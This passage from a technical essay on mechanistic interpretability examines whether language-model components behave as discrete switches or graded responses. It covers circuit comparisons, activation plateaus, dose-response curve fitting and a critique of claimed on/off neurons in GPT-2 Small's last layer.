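This result is informative only if the method can detect a real difference, so the team built a task that has one. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, a small transformer had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Six models learned both rules and passed an ablation check. Removing attention heads in the later layers damaged only copying, and removing the feed-forward layers there damaged only the use of the table.

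| Comparison in the two-rule task | Jaccard index | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Two circuits for the same rule | 0.789 | 0.999 (accuracy on new data relative to the original) |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.211 | −0.056 (transfer efficiency) |

The connections found for one rule didn't help with the other. The cue therefore selects between two computations, which is strong evidence that these models meet the third criterion. But the cue has only two values, so the experiment can't show whether there is a threshold, and the team didn't look for the component that detects the cue.

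The Pythia results show that a difference between circuits isn't enough to establish a difference in computation. They don't show that Gemma uses a single method for addition, because adding longer numbers might require a new method, whereas copying rare words doesn't.

### How much circuits vary anyway

Researchers can find different circuits for the same model and task depending on which examples they use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the data for three standard tasks. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561, so two circuits with 100 connections each would typically share about 72. The importance of a connection also varied between inputs, with a standard deviation of about half its average, even when the team measured it exactly.

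Better methods can reduce this variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher introduced a scoring method in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) that gave more consistent circuits across samples in many of their tests. For image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between repeated runs. A method can still consistently return one circuit when others would work equally well.

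Some differences persisted with the better scoring method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that GPT-2 Small's circuits for matching verbs to subjects fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. In one case, they used a circuit from one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, and it encouraged singular verbs instead. This suggests the circuits really differ, but one example isn't enough to tell how often circuits fail to transfer. Méloux and colleagues found a much higher overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing prompts, perhaps partly because they compared circuits for whole datasets rather than single sentences.

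The search settings also affect which circuit is found. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tried thousands of combinations of published settings on one task in GPT-2 Small. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Some of this low overlap is due to size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 that lies entirely within one of 10,000 has an overlap of 0.1%. But with size held fixed, 27% of pairs still differed in whether early, middle or late layers mattered most.

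Mahale also found that the circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated, so, unlike the ones in Pythia, they were not interchangeable. But Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly changed the inputs and kept the search the same, while Mahale changed the search. A comparison across a threshold should use identical settings on both sides, and then be repeated under other reasonable settings to check that the result holds.

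### Controls for the addition study

Splitting the problems in each class into two random halves would show how similar two estimates of the same circuit are. This sets a limit on the similarity to expect between classes. If the halves of one class have a correlation of $r_A$ and the halves of another have $r_B$, two identical circuits would show a correlation of only about

$$\sqrt{r_A r_B},$$

assuming that the noise is independent and that each comparison uses the same number of problems. With $r_A = 0.9$ for an easy class and $r_B = 0.4$ for a hard one, this is 0.6. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 between the classes could then come entirely from noise. For sets of connections, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a Jaccard index of at least 0.8 across resamples before calling a circuit stable.

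The model's accuracy should also differ as little as possible between the classes. When the model rarely gives the right answer, copying a head's output can restore little of that answer's probability, so the scores are small and noisy. Nikankin and colleagues avoided this by using only problems that the model solved. For long numbers, though, the solved problems may be unusually easy, for instance by involving little carrying. Researchers would have to match the classes for carrying as well as accuracy.

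The most direct control is to test each class's circuit on the other class. Researchers would keep only the connections found for one class, replace the signals on all others, and run the network on inputs from the neighbouring class. If each circuit works about as well on the other class as that class's own circuit, there is no evidence of a change in computation. If both fail, but circuits found from two halves of the same class can replace each other, a change is much more likely.

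Results are harder to interpret when circuits fail in only one direction across a boundary. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words, so comparing circuits of equal size would be fairer.

The exchange must also keep only the selected connections. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components raised the accuracy of the shared Pythia circuits by 22 to 85 percentage points, and an increase like this could hide a real difference between the circuits. For addition, the search should also treat each token position separately, because a circuit might use the same connection for different digits in short and long numbers.

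If the circuits still differed after these controls, researchers would still need to find the detector. They could patch between classes instead of within them, for example by copying one component's activation from a problem with equal lengths into one with unequal lengths. If that component is the detector, the model should switch to the heads and neurons that matter for equal lengths, even though the prompt hasn't changed.

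## Measuring whether a response is a step or a slope

Comparing circuits can show whether different components produce the output on each side of a threshold, but not whether the detector has two levels with a narrow transition zone between them. The model's answers don't show this either, because an output can look like a step even when everything inside the model changes gradually.

### Steps that the output stage creates

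Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and the difference between their logits rises in a straight line by $k$ for each unit of the input property $t$. The probability of the first token is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-\theta)}},$$

and it goes from 10% to 90% over a range of $2\ln 9/k$. With $k = 2$, this is about 2.2 units. If the property usually varies over 50 units, the change will look like a switch, although the logits change no faster at the threshold than anywhere else. If the model always picks the likelier token, its answer changes at a single point, however small $k$ is.

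Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a real example. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say certain statements, after showing it up to 128 answers typical of some persona, such as a narcissist. They also steered the model towards the persona by adding a fixed vector to its activations at a strength $m$. With $N$ examples in the prompt, they modelled the probability $p$ of an answer that fits the persona as

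$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = am + b + \gamma N^{c},$$

where $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The left-hand side is the *log-odds*, which equals the logit difference when only two answers are possible. No term on the right contains a threshold, yet a slight change in $m$ or $N$ can reverse the model's usual answer when the log-odds are near zero. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones. The sudden change in behaviour therefore needs no sudden change inside the model. The fit is to average probabilities, however, so it doesn't prove that the activations behind them are graded.

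Scoring rules can create steps too. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) considers a rule that counts an answer as correct only if all $k$ of its parts are correct. If each part is correct with probability $s$, independently of the others, the whole answer is correct with probability $s^k$. For ten parts, raising $s$ from 0.80 to 0.95 raises this probability from 11% to 60%.

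Other measures make a response look flat at first. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, point out that words related to a concept can become more likely long before any of them appear in sampled text. They also prove, for a simplified model, that at small strengths steering raises the loss in proportion to the square of the strength, so the loss curve starts flat even though the model's logits change linearly. Plotting the logit difference and the internal activations avoids both problems.

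### Varying only the property

A dose-response test should change the input property in small steps across the threshold and keep everything else the same, which is difficult with text. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored each question from −3 to +3 for how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal. In 19 of the 21 models with the most reliable fits, the share of "Yes" answers jumped significantly between −1 and 0. The share was roughly flat on either side of the jump.

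The output stage alone can't easily explain this, because it flattens a curve near 0% and 100%, whereas the median model's share of "Yes" answers to helpful actions levelled off near 50%. But a change in the type of question could explain it. A tool that acts in the wrong direction always has a negative score, and every question with a score of zero involved a tool that acted in the right direction and slightly overshot. A model that checked only the direction, not how much the tool helped, would show much the same jump. The width of the transition between −1 and 0 is also unknown, because the scores are whole numbers.

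Numbers raise a similar problem. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examines the boundaries where numbers gain a digit. It uses a test from research on human perception, in which two stimuli on opposite sides of a category boundary should have representations further apart than two equally spaced stimuli on the same side. Researchers could compare the distance between a model's activations for 99 and 100 with the distance for 98 and 99. But 100 also has an extra digit, so a larger distance could come from that change in the text rather than from a category the model has learned.

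If the property takes only whole-number values, as in line breaking, researchers can vary the model's internal estimate in smaller steps, though the estimate may never take the values in between on real text.

### A curve for each stage

The next task is to plot a separate curve for each stage: the model's estimate of the property, the candidate detector, the components that depend on the detector, the logit difference and the final probability. If the estimate rises in a straight line and the detector has two flat levels, the step arises between those two stages. If every curve is straight except the final probability, the step comes from converting logits to probabilities. The curves can't show whether the detector causes the later changes; testing that requires interventions.

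*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) makes part of this comparison by testing the model's choices and its logit difference separately. As the evidence for one answer grows, the model should choose that answer more often and the logit difference in its favor should increase. This is a useful check that the evidence affects the response, but a slope or a step could produce both increases, so researchers also have to examine the shape of the response curve.

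*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gurnee and others mixed the embeddings of two tokens in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportion. From the middle layers onwards, they switched sharply from one token's value to the other's, so the step arose well before the output stage.

The horizontal axis has to be the input property or an activation that researchers vary directly. It can't be network depth, as it is in the recovery curve for Gaperon's trigger phrase.

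Averaging across prompts can make abrupt steps look gradual, so researchers should also plot the response to each prompt and, where the data allow it, fit each one separately.

### Fitting a line and a step

A straight line has two parameters. A smooth step needs four:

$$y(t) = L + \frac{H-L}{1+e^{-(t-\theta)/\beta}},$$

where $L$ and $H$ are the lower and upper levels, $\theta$ is the threshold and $\beta$ sets the width. The curve covers the middle 80% of its rise over a range of $2\beta\ln 9$, or about $4.4\beta$. The response $y$ should be an activation or a logit difference. When it is a probability, a logistic curve will often fit better than a line simply because of the output stage.

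The two levels where the curve flattens need to be free parameters. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for people's choices, with "lapse rates" that let the curve level off above 0% and below 100%. Dong and colleagues fitted a logistic curve without lapse rates and took the threshold to be where it crosses 50%. In 9 of their 21 models, the share of "Yes" answers never reached 50%, so the fitted threshold did not correspond to any crossing in the data.

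A response can fit a straight line well and still be a step. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along directions for five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, gave responses that fit straight lines with an $R^2$ of at least 0.90, meaning that each line accounted for at least 90% of the variation. With evenly spaced doses, a perfect jump in the middle of the range would give 0.75, so these responses are not perfect jumps. But a two-ReLU step whose transition zone covers the middle 40% of the range gives 0.92, even though it is flat elsewhere.

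A test also has to cover a wide enough range of doses to show any flat levels on either side. Bigelow and colleagues found that behaviour changed roughly in a straight line at steering strengths between −1 and 1, and levelled off outside that range.

Researchers can compare the curves by how well they predict data left out of the fit. Van Rooyen uses the average difference in log probability, which for a step and a line is

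$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ln q_{\text{step}}(y_i) - \ln q_{\text{line}}(y_i)\big].$$

Here $q_{\text{step}}(y_i)$ and $q_{\text{line}}(y_i)$ are the probabilities, or probability densities, that the two fitted models gave to the held-out measurement $y_i$. A positive $\Delta$ favours the step. The step's two extra parameters give it no automatic advantage, because neither model was fitted to these measurements. Holding out whole prompts is best, since measurements from the same prompt tend to be similar.

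If a logistic curve fits the response better than a straight line does, that shows only that the response bends. A logistic curve may fit even the output of a single ReLU neuron better than a line does, so the comparison should include the ReLU's shape, which has one bend, as a third candidate. None of the three can describe a curve that rises and then falls, such as the inverted V in Gemma3-27B, so researchers should plot the response before fitting any curve.

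### Width compared with natural inputs

Whether a transition counts as narrow depends on how much the property varies across real inputs. Suppose the transition is 2.2 units wide and the property is normally distributed around the threshold. If the standard deviation is 10 units, about 9% of inputs fall inside the transition zone, and the response is nearly two-valued. If it is 1 unit, about 73% fall inside, and the same curve gives a mostly graded response.

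A paper should therefore report the width in the property's own units and the share of natural inputs that fall inside it. Neither number shows that the output depends on the detector.

### Looking for two clusters

If a detector has two levels, its values on natural inputs should form two clusters. But two clusters don't prove that the detector has two levels, because the inputs may already be clustered, as with the parliamentary speeches used to test Pythia-70M's German neuron.

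A better test uses natural inputs spread evenly across the threshold. Suppose the inputs span 20 units and the detector follows a logistic curve that takes 2.2 units to rise from 10% to 90% of the way between its lower and upper levels. About 11% of the detector's values will then lie between those two points, compared with 80% for a detector that rises in a straight line over the whole range.

Noise can hide the clusters. Two equally common groups with bell-shaped distributions of the same width produce two visible peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Researchers can compare one-group and two-group models instead of looking for peaks, but this can also give the wrong answer.

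Van Rooyen tested a procedure from brain research for deciding whether responses to a faint stimulus vary smoothly or fall into two states. He simulated 12,000 datasets of the kind a language-model study might produce, with responses that varied smoothly in every one. The original procedure wrongly found two states in 989 of them.

The errors occurred partly because items had different thresholds. At a given stimulus strength, some items were above their thresholds and others below, so the responses split into two groups even though each item responded gradually. When the thresholds varied most, the procedure was wrong 651 times in 1,000. An adapted version made no such errors and detected 599 of 600 two-state datasets, though all 600 were easy cases. Its uncertainty intervals were often too narrow.

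The same problem would arise in a test of whether a model recognises names, because some names may take more information to recognise than others. The graded alternative should therefore allow each name its own threshold. The variation has to come from different inputs, because a model with fixed weights computes essentially the same activations every time it runs on the same prompt.

### Setting the detector to intermediate values

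Researchers can also hold the input fixed and gradually move the detector from its "off" level to its "on" level. If the logit difference changes in proportion, the detector's effect on it is graded, and any step in the model's normal response must come from the detector or an earlier stage. If the logit difference jumps, later components have a threshold, but the detector may still be graded on real inputs, as with a blended subspace.

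According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Jack Lindsey found that weakening a sparse-autoencoder feature changed the output almost as much as removing it, while doubling it had a much smaller effect than removing it. Later layers therefore seem to respond strongly to changes below a feature's usual value and more weakly to changes above it. That would fit a step, but a general result about features can't show that any particular feature has two flat levels.

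### Mixing the activations of two prompts

A related method needs no candidate detector, because it varies a whole activation. When Janiak and colleagues mixed the early activations $A$ and $B$ of two prompts, they measured how far the output moved:

$$d(\alpha) = \big\lVert F(A) - F\big(A+\alpha(B-A)\big)\big\rVert .$$

$F$ is the residual stream after the last layer, and $\alpha$ is the share of $B$ in the mixture. One pair, ending in "picked up the phone to call her" and "picked up the phone to call him", gave a plateau, a jump and another plateau. Another pair, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave a nearly straight line. Janiak and colleagues call the areas of little change *stable regions*, and later papers call them *activation plateaus*.

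The team measured the output before it was converted to probabilities, so the conversion didn't create these jumps. The logit difference between the two prompts' most likely next tokens followed a similar curve.

The evidence that jumps sharpen with model size and training came from a larger test of OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. In the smaller OLMo model, the sharpening stopped earlier in training. The team saw similar jumps in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

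Gemma may be less of an exception than this suggests, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report plateaus in Gemma-2-9B in their rotation experiments. They measured the rotation angle at which the change in later activations reaches a set level, normally half the largest change that the less responsive of two directions can produce. A gradual curve also reaches that level at some angle, so the plateau is visible only in the full curve.

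It is less clear what separates the regions. Janiak and colleagues suggest that they correspond to differences in meaning. They also sorted the pairs by the steepest slope of $d(\alpha)/d(1)$, where a straight line would have a slope of 1 throughout. Pairs below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and pairs above 10 had different ones. After only one layer, an activation may still mostly represent the current token, so many of the jumps could reflect a change of token rather than a change in meaning. Different tokens don't always produce a jump, though, as the "mist" and "dust" pair shows.

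A jump in the output is also much larger than the change when one neuron crosses its threshold. In the gated linear units of Qwen2-0.5B's last layer, hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign between the two ends of a mixture, but the output usually jumped only once. This count is a minimum because it covers only one layer and misses gates that changed sign and then changed back.

### Are mixed activations too unnatural?

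A mixture of two activations may be unlike anything the model computes on real text. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around a circle, which keeps their length constant, and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed. A low speed means the layers bring nearby activations closer together relative to others, and a high speed means they push them apart.

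On a circle through two natural activations, the speed was low near each one and peaked between them. Pairs of synthetic activations usually had no such peak, even when they matched the mean and covariance of natural ones, so the jumps don't occur between just any two vectors. A natural pair had a higher peak than a synthetic pair about 94% to over 99% of the time, depending on the model.

This answers only half of the objection. The middle of a mixture lies near the peak, while natural activations usually lie in the low-speed areas, which the paper calls *basins*. The jump therefore shows how the model handles an activation it rarely produces. A text that is half English and half Chinese may have activations far from the midpoint between typical English and typical Chinese ones, so the mixture can't show how the model responds to mixed text.

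Some basins correspond to recognisable properties. In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek activations fell into separate basins along the directions between the languages. Finlayson and colleagues used these basins to choose a separate steering strength for each token. On web text, a Chinese token was then the model's top prediction 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. On Wikipedia, the gain was only one percentage point. The boundaries are evidently informative about the model's behaviour, but steering with them worked only slightly better than using one well-chosen strength.

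In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and ordinary answers also tended to fall into different basins. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. The published maps show only a few responses to clearly harmless or clearly harmful requests. Borderline requests would test for a threshold much better, because their activations could fall into either basin or lie between them.

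### Normalisation and many small effects

Language models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, and this *normalisation* can bend a straight line into an S-shape. Suppose $A$ and $B$ have the same length and are at right angles. Halfway between them, the mixture is only 71% as long, and its direction turns twice as fast as at either end. This effect is mild, but if $A$ and $B$ are 150° apart, the direction turns about 15 times as fast in the middle as at the ends, which would look like a jump.

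Steering has a similar problem. Let a vector be as long as the residual stream $h$ and at right angles to it. If researchers add it at strength $m$, the share of the rescaled stream that points along it is

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+m^2}},$$

which is 0.71 at $m = 1$, 0.89 at $m = 2$ and 0.98 at $m = 5$. From large negative to large positive strengths, this makes an S-shaped curve with two flat levels, and the middle 80% of the rise takes up about 2.7 times the length of $h$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that at very large strengths a transformer's logits depend only on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt. Flat ends on a steering curve are therefore weak evidence for a two-level detector, although a much narrower transition needs some other explanation.

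Normalisation doesn't seem to be the main cause of the plateaus. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) mixed activations in GPT-2 Large in a way that kept the mixtures from becoming unusually short, and still found clear plateaus. The curves were almost the same in a version of the model without normalisation. But that version started from the trained original, so a model trained without normalisation from the start might behave differently.

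The plateaus came from the feed-forward layers. When Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the output of every feed-forward layer at its average over the mixtures, the plateaus disappeared. Doing the same to the attention layers had little effect. The jump became sharper with each layer between the mixing and the measurement, so no single layer was responsible.

Small effects in many layers can compound into a sharp jump. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers. If each of the 35 layers after the first increased the differences near the boundary by 10%, those differences would grow by a factor of $1.1^{35}$, or about 28. None of these layers would contain a sharp detector, and removing any one of them would make the jump only slightly less steep.

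A plateau in the output therefore doesn't locate a detector, or even show that there is one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus might reflect a general robustness to small changes, or a tendency to return unusual activations to the range that real text produces. To link a jump to a particular component, researchers could mix the activations again while holding that component at its "off" level, and then at its "on" level. If it is the detector, the jump should disappear both times, and the output should stay on the first plateau when the component is held off and on the second when it is held on.

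## Switch or indicator: on/off neurons in GPT-2

The on/off neurons that Balogh described in GPT-2 Small are a good case for applying all three criteria to a single claim. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* argues that the model's last feed-forward layer, layer 11, treats each token in one of two ways, either passing it through nearly unchanged or applying a substantial nonlinear correction. This claim is easier to check than most because Balogh published the results that count against a switch alongside those that suggest one.

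### Eight levels of agreement

Layer 11 has 3,072 neurons. Seven of them are on for most tokens, and neuron N2123 fires mainly when they are off. Balogh grouped about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text by how many of the seven were on. For each group, Balogh then set the whole layer's output to zero and recorded the rise in *perplexity*, a measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

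| Neurons on, out of seven | Share of tokens | N2123 fires | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

A follow-up study, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), looked for the same pattern in a GPT-2 with random weights. The exception neuron's firing rate varied by less than 2 percentage points across the levels in that model, compared with 94 points in the trained one. Training must therefore have produced the pattern. But training also produces graded responses, so this control can't show that the pattern is a switch.

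The layer's importance falls at every level, so the rows don't divide into two separate modes, though the top and bottom rows alone look as if they do. Its importance is still well above zero when all seven neurons are on, whereas removing the layer would do almost no harm if those tokens bypassed it. N2123 changes more abruptly, but about two-thirds of its firings come from tokens with one to four of the seven neurons on. An average of two of the seven are on when it fires.

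These are averages, so there could still be a step, with each token getting either the full correction or none, and the share of corrected tokens changing from level to level. The levels are also somewhat arbitrary. In the follow-up, only 0.1% of tokens had none of the seven neurons on, compared with 2.3% in the first study, although both used text from the same collection.

The follow-up also measured how the layer changes the probability of the correct next token. On average, the layer raised this probability by 18.7 percentage points when none of the seven neurons were on and lowered it by 2.0 points when all of them were. The average effect changed from helpful to harmful between four and five neurons, where it fell by only 1.8 points, compared with 9.3 points between zero and one. Balogh calls this crossover sharp because the confidence intervals on both sides exclude zero. Those intervals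 make the sign of each average reliable, but they don't show that the change is abrupt.

### Does N2123 have two levels?

The best evidence for two levels is the distribution of N2123's activation. Balogh found a large group of values near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. In the follow-up, a neuron usually counts as "on" when its activation exceeds 0.1, and N2123 does so on 70.9% of tokens. It is a rare exception detector, active on 11.3% of tokens, only with a cutoff of 1.0. That cutoff is reasonable because values between the two groups are scarcest there, and the results held for cutoffs from 0.7 to 1.5.

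However, the neuron's activation function, GELU, doesn't seem to create these groups. It turns a weighted sum of about 0.45 into 0.3 and a sum of about 1.6 into 1.5, and its output rises almost linearly between those points. The weighted sums must therefore fall into two groups before the neuron applies GELU. Earlier layers may have separated the tokens, or the text may contain two common kinds of token. Balogh suggests that the trained network uses the flat parts of GELU to make clean decisions, but neither of N2123's groups lies on a flat part.

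Another argument for on/off decisions comes from predicting which tokens need the layer. Balogh trained a classifier to identify the 25% of tokens with the largest nonlinear corrections, using the activations of eight neurons. It was right 79.2% of the time with only each neuron's on/off state and 78.8% of the time with the exact activations, so reducing them to on or off seemed to lose no information useful for the prediction.

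Both figures are only slightly better than always answering "no", which would be right about 75% of the time. The eight neurons are also a different set from the one in the table. They include only one of the seven usually-on neurons and exclude N2123. Balogh chose them because their firing rates differed most between two groups of tokens, and this selection favours on/off values.

Even a large advantage over guessing wouldn't show that the response has two levels. If the size of the correction rose linearly with one neuron's activation, a single cutoff on that activation would still pick out the top 25% of tokens perfectly, because the classifier only has to predict a yes-or-no label. When Balogh predicted the size of the layer's output instead, the exact activations explained 36% of the variation and the on/off states only 22%. The exact activations therefore carry information about the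 size of the output that the on/off states lack, even if they add little to a prediction of whether a token is in the top quarter.

### Why a failed polynomial fit proves little

Balogh also tested whether the layers compute a smooth function. Balogh removed the part of a layer's output that a linear function could explain, then fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the rest. In the highly nonlinear layers, the polynomials never explained more than 6% of the variation in new data. Balogh takes this as a sign that the layers make discrete decisions instead of following a smooth curve.

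But polynomials can also fit smooth functions poorly. The best polynomial of degree 7 explains less than 10% of the variation in $\sin(30x)$ between −1 and 1. A step is much easier to fit. After a straight line has explained 75% of the variation, a cubic explains 44% of what remains, and a polynomial of degree 7 explains 70%. If a layer's nonlinear part were a single step along a known direction, the fits should have explained far more than 6%.

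The number of variables is more likely the problem. The input to layer 11 has 768 dimensions, and a general cubic in 768 variables has about 76 million coefficients for each output, too many to estimate from a few hundred thousand tokens. In a check on layer 9, Balogh first compressed the input to between 10 and 100 dimensions, and cubic fits then explained 3% to 4% of the variation. But this compression keeps the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the ones the neurons respond to. A fit that lacks the relevant directions will fail whether the response along them is abrupt or gradual.

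A good polynomial fit doesn't rule out thresholds either. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derived polynomial approximations that explained most of the variation in small image classifiers, even though the networks were built from ReLU neurons. In GPT-2, Balogh's polynomials fitted only paragraph breaks well, which Balogh describes as the simplest switching pattern, with one condition and one outcome. If the clearest example of on/off behaviour is the easiest to fit, a poor fit elsewhere can't be a sign of on/off behaviour. It may instead mean that many neurons contribute small bends in different directions.

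### Why N2123 can't be the cause

N2123 has almost no influence on the model's predictions. Setting it to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every level of agreement, and forcing it on when the usually-on neurons agreed had no measurable effect. Balogh therefore calls it diagnostic rather than causal, and compares it to a display that shows the result of a vote.

The architecture removes the usual doubt about whether backup routes explain a null result like this one. All the neurons in a feed-forward layer read the same input at the same time, so N2123 can't alter what the other 3,071 compute. Layer 11 is also the last layer, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) points out that a neuron there can affect only the final logits. N2123 has no later component to turn on or off, so it couldn't be the detector in a switch even if removing it had damaged the model.

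N2123 can still predict how much the layer matters, because both depend on the same residual stream. A shared cause like this is usually why an indicator looks like a detector. Similarly, the Gaperon features recognised the planted phrase without controlling the language. Before running an ablation, researchers can sometimes rule out a component by checking whether any path runs from it to the computation it is supposed to control.

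The two sides of the proposed switch don't differ much in content either. According to Balogh, N2123 writes to the residual stream in nearly the same direction as the average of the seven usually-on neurons, with a cosine similarity of 0.838. Most of the other neurons that the follow-up names as parts of the mechanism fired about as often when N2123 was firing as they did overall, with ratios between 0.96 and 1.01. That comparison used the low cutoff of 0.1, so it could miss differences in how strongly the neurons fired. Still, it gives no sign that one set of neurons takes over from another, which the third criterion requires.

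### An earlier account: adjusting confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already explained N2123 differently, as one of six *entropy neurons* in GPT-2 Small. These neurons adjust the model's confidence with little effect on which token it ranks highest. Three of the other five, N584, N2378 and N2910, also belong to the group of 20 neurons that Balogh calls the exception handler.

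Entropy neurons write almost entirely in directions that have little direct effect on the logits. What they write makes the residual stream longer, and the final normalisation then shrinks everything else in it. If a neuron adds a component $n$ times as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it, the logits shrink by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n^2}}.$$

With $n = 0.75$, this factor is 0.8. A logit difference of 4 between two tokens becomes 3.2, and the probability of the preferred token falls from 98% to 96%. Because the effect grows smoothly with $n$, an entropy neuron acts more as a gradual control than as a switch.

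This account may explain why, in the follow-up, removing N2123 and four neurons that nearly always fire with it raised perplexity by only 0.2%, even though the five produce 54% of the exception handler path's output, measured by length. Balogh proposes that they generally push the output towards common words such as "the" and "in", and that the rest of the stream overrides this push. If much of their output lies in directions that barely affect the logits, its length is a poor guide to its importance. The length of the whole layer's output, which Balogh found to be 2.8 times as large when none of the seven neurons were on as when all of them were, could be a poor guide for the same reason.

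Perplexity may also miss some of a neuron's effects. Stolfo and colleagues found that one entropy neuron, N2378, slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong. These effects partly cancel in an average, so the team measured the absolute change in loss on each token. In text that repeated itself, holding N2123 at its earlier average made the model slightly less certain. N2123 may therefore slightly affect confidence but otherwise only indicate how much the layer does.

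There is better evidence for entropy neurons in other models than for the on/off pattern. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, although normalisation explained much less of their effect in Pythia and Gemma. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) selected entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B.

### Many neurons or a narrow layer

Balogh responds to the null result by suggesting that the decision may be spread across the whole layer, so that no single neuron matters much. This is plausible, since individual heads in Gaperon-8B also had small effects although their sum controlled the language. But removing larger groups of neurons has so far given this idea limited support. In the follow-up, zeroing all 20 exception neurons raised perplexity by 2.1%, whereas removing the entire layer had raised it by 16.9% in the first study. If the decision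 is distributed, most of it must lie outside the neurons Balogh named.

Balogh also raises the alternative possibility that a layer with only 3,072 neurons has too little room for gradual responses, so training forces its neurons into sharp ones. If so, on/off behaviour saves space in a small model and should fade as layers get wider. The pattern did not recur in GPT-2 Medium, which has 4,096 neurons per layer, or in GPT-2 Large, which has 5,120.

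That failure is weaker evidence than it seems. For the main comparison, Balogh tested neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small, but neuron numbering is arbitrary and differs between separately trained models. In GPT-2 Medium, Balogh also tested layer 11, which is in the middle of that model. Balogh now predicts that larger models have an equivalent structure in their last layer, but has not tested this. An automatic search may not find it, because the follow-up's automatic search missed the known group of neurons even in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small.

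*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) used a better test that doesn't depend on index numbers. It replaced a layer of GPT-2 Medium with its best linear approximation and recorded how much the loss rose on each token. If the model sorted tokens into two kinds, some regions of the residual stream should contain mostly tokens that need the nonlinear layer, and others mostly tokens that don't. None of 20 clusters was clean in this sense in any of the three layers tested, including the last. Given one token that needed the nonlinear computation and one that didn't, a classifier for the last layer ranked the first higher only 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. In layer 12, the loss typically rose by close to zero, with a long tail of larger values.

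The same study shows how an indicator can mislead. The direction that the classifiers had learned correlated with whether a token was a function word such as "the", by as much as 0.62 in some layers, but function-word status had almost no correlation with the actual rise in loss. Lists of tokens that seemed to need the layer in one set of articles also failed to predict which tokens needed it in another. Balogh concluded that context mattered to whether a token needed nonlinear processing, and that the link with function words was a by-product.

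Researchers could separate distributed routing from the effect of a narrow layer by training several models that differ only in feed-forward width, for example 1,536, 3,072 and 12,288 neurons. Comparing the existing GPT-2 models can't do this, because they also differ in depth and residual stream size. For each new model, researchers would identify the usually-on neurons again and pair tokens from the two ends of the agreement scale.

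The intervention should come before the last layer, where a real detector would have to be. Researchers would find the part of the incoming residual stream that predicts the level of agreement and replace it in small steps with the corresponding part from the other token. After each step, they would measure which of the layer's neurons affect the logits. If routing is distributed, one set of neurons should replace another over a narrow range at every width, even if no single neuron looks on/off. If narrow layers force sharp responses, the change should be abrupt in the narrowest model and become gradual as the layers widen. A gradual change at every width would mean that N2123 indicates a graded quantity and that layer 11 contains no switch for it to indicate.
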